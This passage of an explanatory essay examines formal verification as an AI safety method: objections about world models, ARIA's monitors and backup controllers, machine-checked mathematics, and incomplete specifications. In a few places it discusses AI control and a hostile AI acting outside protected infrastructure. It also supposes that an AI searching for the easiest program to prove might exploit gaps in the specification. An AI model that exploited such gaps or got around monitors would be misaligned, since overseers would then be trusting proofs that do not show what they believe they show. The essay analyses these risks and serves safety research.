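His main objection, which Littlewood and Strigini had raised about ordinary software, is that a proof applies to a description and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

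The tank has the same weakness. If its thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, water at 80°C registers as 75°C. The checker then allows up to 9.5 degrees of heating, and the water can reach 84.5°C. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the thermometer is accurate.

Dickson also argued that the most serious threats involve biology and society, for which nobody has a complete set of rules. Proving that a DNA sequence could never harm anyone would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

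Even with complete rules, predicting what a system will do requires data about its starting conditions. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Someone who receives a proof must also check that it describes the machine they are using, and that the machine has no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check this. Dickson therefore expected any guarantee about a physical system to require continual inspection of the hardware, which AI companies might not permit.

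### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Omohundro answered that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Johnson and Butler had made the same point about aircraft. The tank is a small example of such a design. Nobody could prove anything about the AI, so a simple program has final control.

He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Others in the discussion replied that knowing the basic laws is very different from being able to calculate with them. Nobody could work out from those laws alone how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers use approximations they have measured for a particular purpose, and build in large margins for whatever the approximations miss.

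A world model can also include margins, such as d in the tank example, but they make safety harder to prove. If d could be as high as 7, water at 80°C could reach 81°C even with the heater off, and no action would be provably safe. Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. If the world model lets other drivers do anything, an accident is possible whatever the car does. The modeller therefore has to assume something about how people drive, and the proof is only as reliable as that assumption.

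Another participant objected that Dickson had attacked the most ambitious version of the proposal. Its supporters had also suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make listed pathogens, which would not require simulating a body. This is a fair reply, but the guarantee would cover only the pathogens on the list, which will not include any that nobody has thought of.

A different critic doubted that proof could cover side effects even among computers, where the rules are completely known. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but it is much harder to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. This objection is more serious than the lack of rules for biology, because better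 science would not resolve it.

Under questioning, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI. When someone pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. ARIA's move to cybersecurity has taken it towards the same aim.

The revised ARIA plan partly addresses the problem of wrong world models. Ammann proposes monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicts, and a simple backup controller that can take over. Suppose someone has half emptied the tank, so the water warms and cools about twice as fast. At 75°C, with 9.5 degrees of heating, the model predicts between 78°C and 80°C, but the real temperature would be about 83°C. A monitor would detect this at once, but the water would already have passed the limit. The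 monitor might take a long time to detect the faulty thermometer, because a constant error of 5 degrees moves each reading only half a degree from its prediction, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary disturbance.

In her plan, Ammann treats one of Dickson's objections as an unsolved research problem. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using. She writes that existing methods for providing that assurance, such as confidential computing, need further work.

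Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but doubted that it would greatly help build world models and write specifications until it was far beyond human experts. Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. The results since then support Omohundro on proofs, but they provide much less evidence about modelling, which Dickson considered the difficult part.

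### Mathematics checked by machine

Proofs have worked best for checking what an AI produces rather than how it behaves. In mathematics, people usually do this with Lean, a language for writing both statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's rules, so people don't have to trust the proof's author.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the system reached silver-medal level on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes how a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved long-standing questions in mathematics without human help, with a computer checking every proof.

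In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, in a paper of 129 pages that took months to check. Claude's task was to write a version that Lean could check. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the statements they still had to prove. The final theorem rests on 29,511 smaller ones, all of which Anthropic had rechecked.

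The proof has 13 million lines, according to SiliconANGLE. Nobody has to read them or know how Claude works, because the statement of the theorem fits on one line and the kernel checks the rest. For this task, inspecting the model would add almost nothing to confidence in the answer.

The kernel's value is easiest to see in results it has not checked. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Readers have to check the arguments for those results themselves or wait for an expert to do so.

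Even a checked proof can prove the wrong statement. If someone leaves the word "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, it becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula that uses subtraction may therefore not mean what its author intended, and it may be much easier to prove. Mathematicians can usually catch such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes far less time than reading the proof, although the definitions for advanced theorems can be long.

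### Software that comes with a proof

Engineers verified important software long before AI could help, but the work was slow. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or between one and two lines per working day. In an American military research programme, verified components of this kind withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

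AI has made it faster to prove that programs meet their specifications. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks in which a language model must write a program that provably meets a formal specification. Standard models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds much of a proof automatically, whereas Lean requires the author to supply more of it, so the Lean tasks did not necessarily require harder programs.

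Later projects dealt with software that people use. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that an AI-assisted proof about Move's borrow checker, which enforces the programming language's rules for accessing data, took 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, but nobody tested this by doing the work both ways. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert found that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps by itself but still needed him as a "project manager".

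In the autumn of 2026 Google DeepMind spent four weeks verifying parts of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that its system, AlphaProof Code, found no new weaknesses in those parts. The researchers also tried it on older versions with known flaws, where the proof failed. This check was useful because a specification that accepted the flawed versions would have been too weak, but it covers only flaws that were already known, as audits of planted faults do. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that people reviewed the work at key stages and that earlier verification by Signal helped speed it up. The proof does not cover the whole app.

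Anthropic and the verification company Theorem aimed to cover many programs, using Claude to turn existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library, would not crash under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the project also exposed hundreds of hidden bugs. One appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests were unlikely to find it. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, which removes the risk that a compiler has introduced a fault. But they cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux.

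### Was the specification the right one?

A program that has been proved never to crash can still do the wrong thing. An image decoder, for example, could turn every photograph into a black rectangle. The usual remedy is to specify more, but it is easy to leave something out. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring every number in the input to appear in the output, and vice versa, rules this out, but a program could still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. The specification also has to say that each number appears equally often in both lists.

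Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted kernel gives feedback that is much harder for an AI to exploit than ordinary tests, because the AI has to prove that its program is correct in all cases. This requirement does rule out programs that memorise the expected answers to a few tests. But a proof doesn't protect against gaps in the specification, and an AI that searches hard for the program that is easiest to prove correct may be especially likely to find them.

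If the AI also writes the specification, a proof shows only that the AI's program matches the AI's own specification. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 took less than half an hour to write a program that carries out the 47 basic instructions of a RISC-V processor and prove that it met its specification. People supplied the requirements but did not write or edit the specifications or the proofs. The program then passed 265 tests and ran 98 million random inputs without crashing. These results are reassuring, but a language model also wrote the 265 tests, so a misreading of the requirements could have affected both the specification and the tests.

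New requirements can also make an old proof inadequate. The tank's specification requires only that the water not be too hot, so a heater that never came on would satisfy it. But the water would cool to a temperature at which *Legionella*, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, can multiply. If the engineers add a rule that the water must stay above 60°C, they will need a new backup and a new proof. Switching the heater off will no longer be a safe response to a bad request, because water just above 60°C could fall to about 55°C within a minute.

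In this example, engineers know about the bacteria and can write down the temperature. Designers of software for general use cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it, as Metz reports in *Cyber Defence*. ARIA likewise acknowledges in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of expected attacks may leave out real ones, so it pays a team of attackers.

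Engineers can avoid a difficult definition by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. If they cannot specify a pedestrian detector, they can at least require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, though they still have to make assumptions about how often its sensors miss something. A chatbot that must not give harmful advice has no measurement comparable to distance, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next.

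Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme is funding tools that search for odd cases a specification allows, so people can see what they are about to approve. It also funds research on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. For example, if a city lets an AI manage its power grid, the people writing the specification may have to decide whether a small risk of a long blackout is better than frequent short ones, and a hospital and a factory may disagree.
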